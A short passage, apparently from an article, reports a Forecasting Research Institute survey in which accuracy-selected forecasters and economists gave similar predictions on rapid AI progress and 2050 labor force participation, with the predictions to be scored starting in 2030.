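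The 38 forecasters Karger's team chose for their accuracy have the best record in these comparisons, and they mostly agreed with the economists. They gave rapid AI progress a slightly lower chance, 12.6%, and their forecasts for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 were almost identical. But they earned their reputation in tournaments mainly about geopolitics, and that experience may not help much in predicting an economy with AI that can do most office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes a plan to compare everyone's predictions with what happens, starting with those for 2030.
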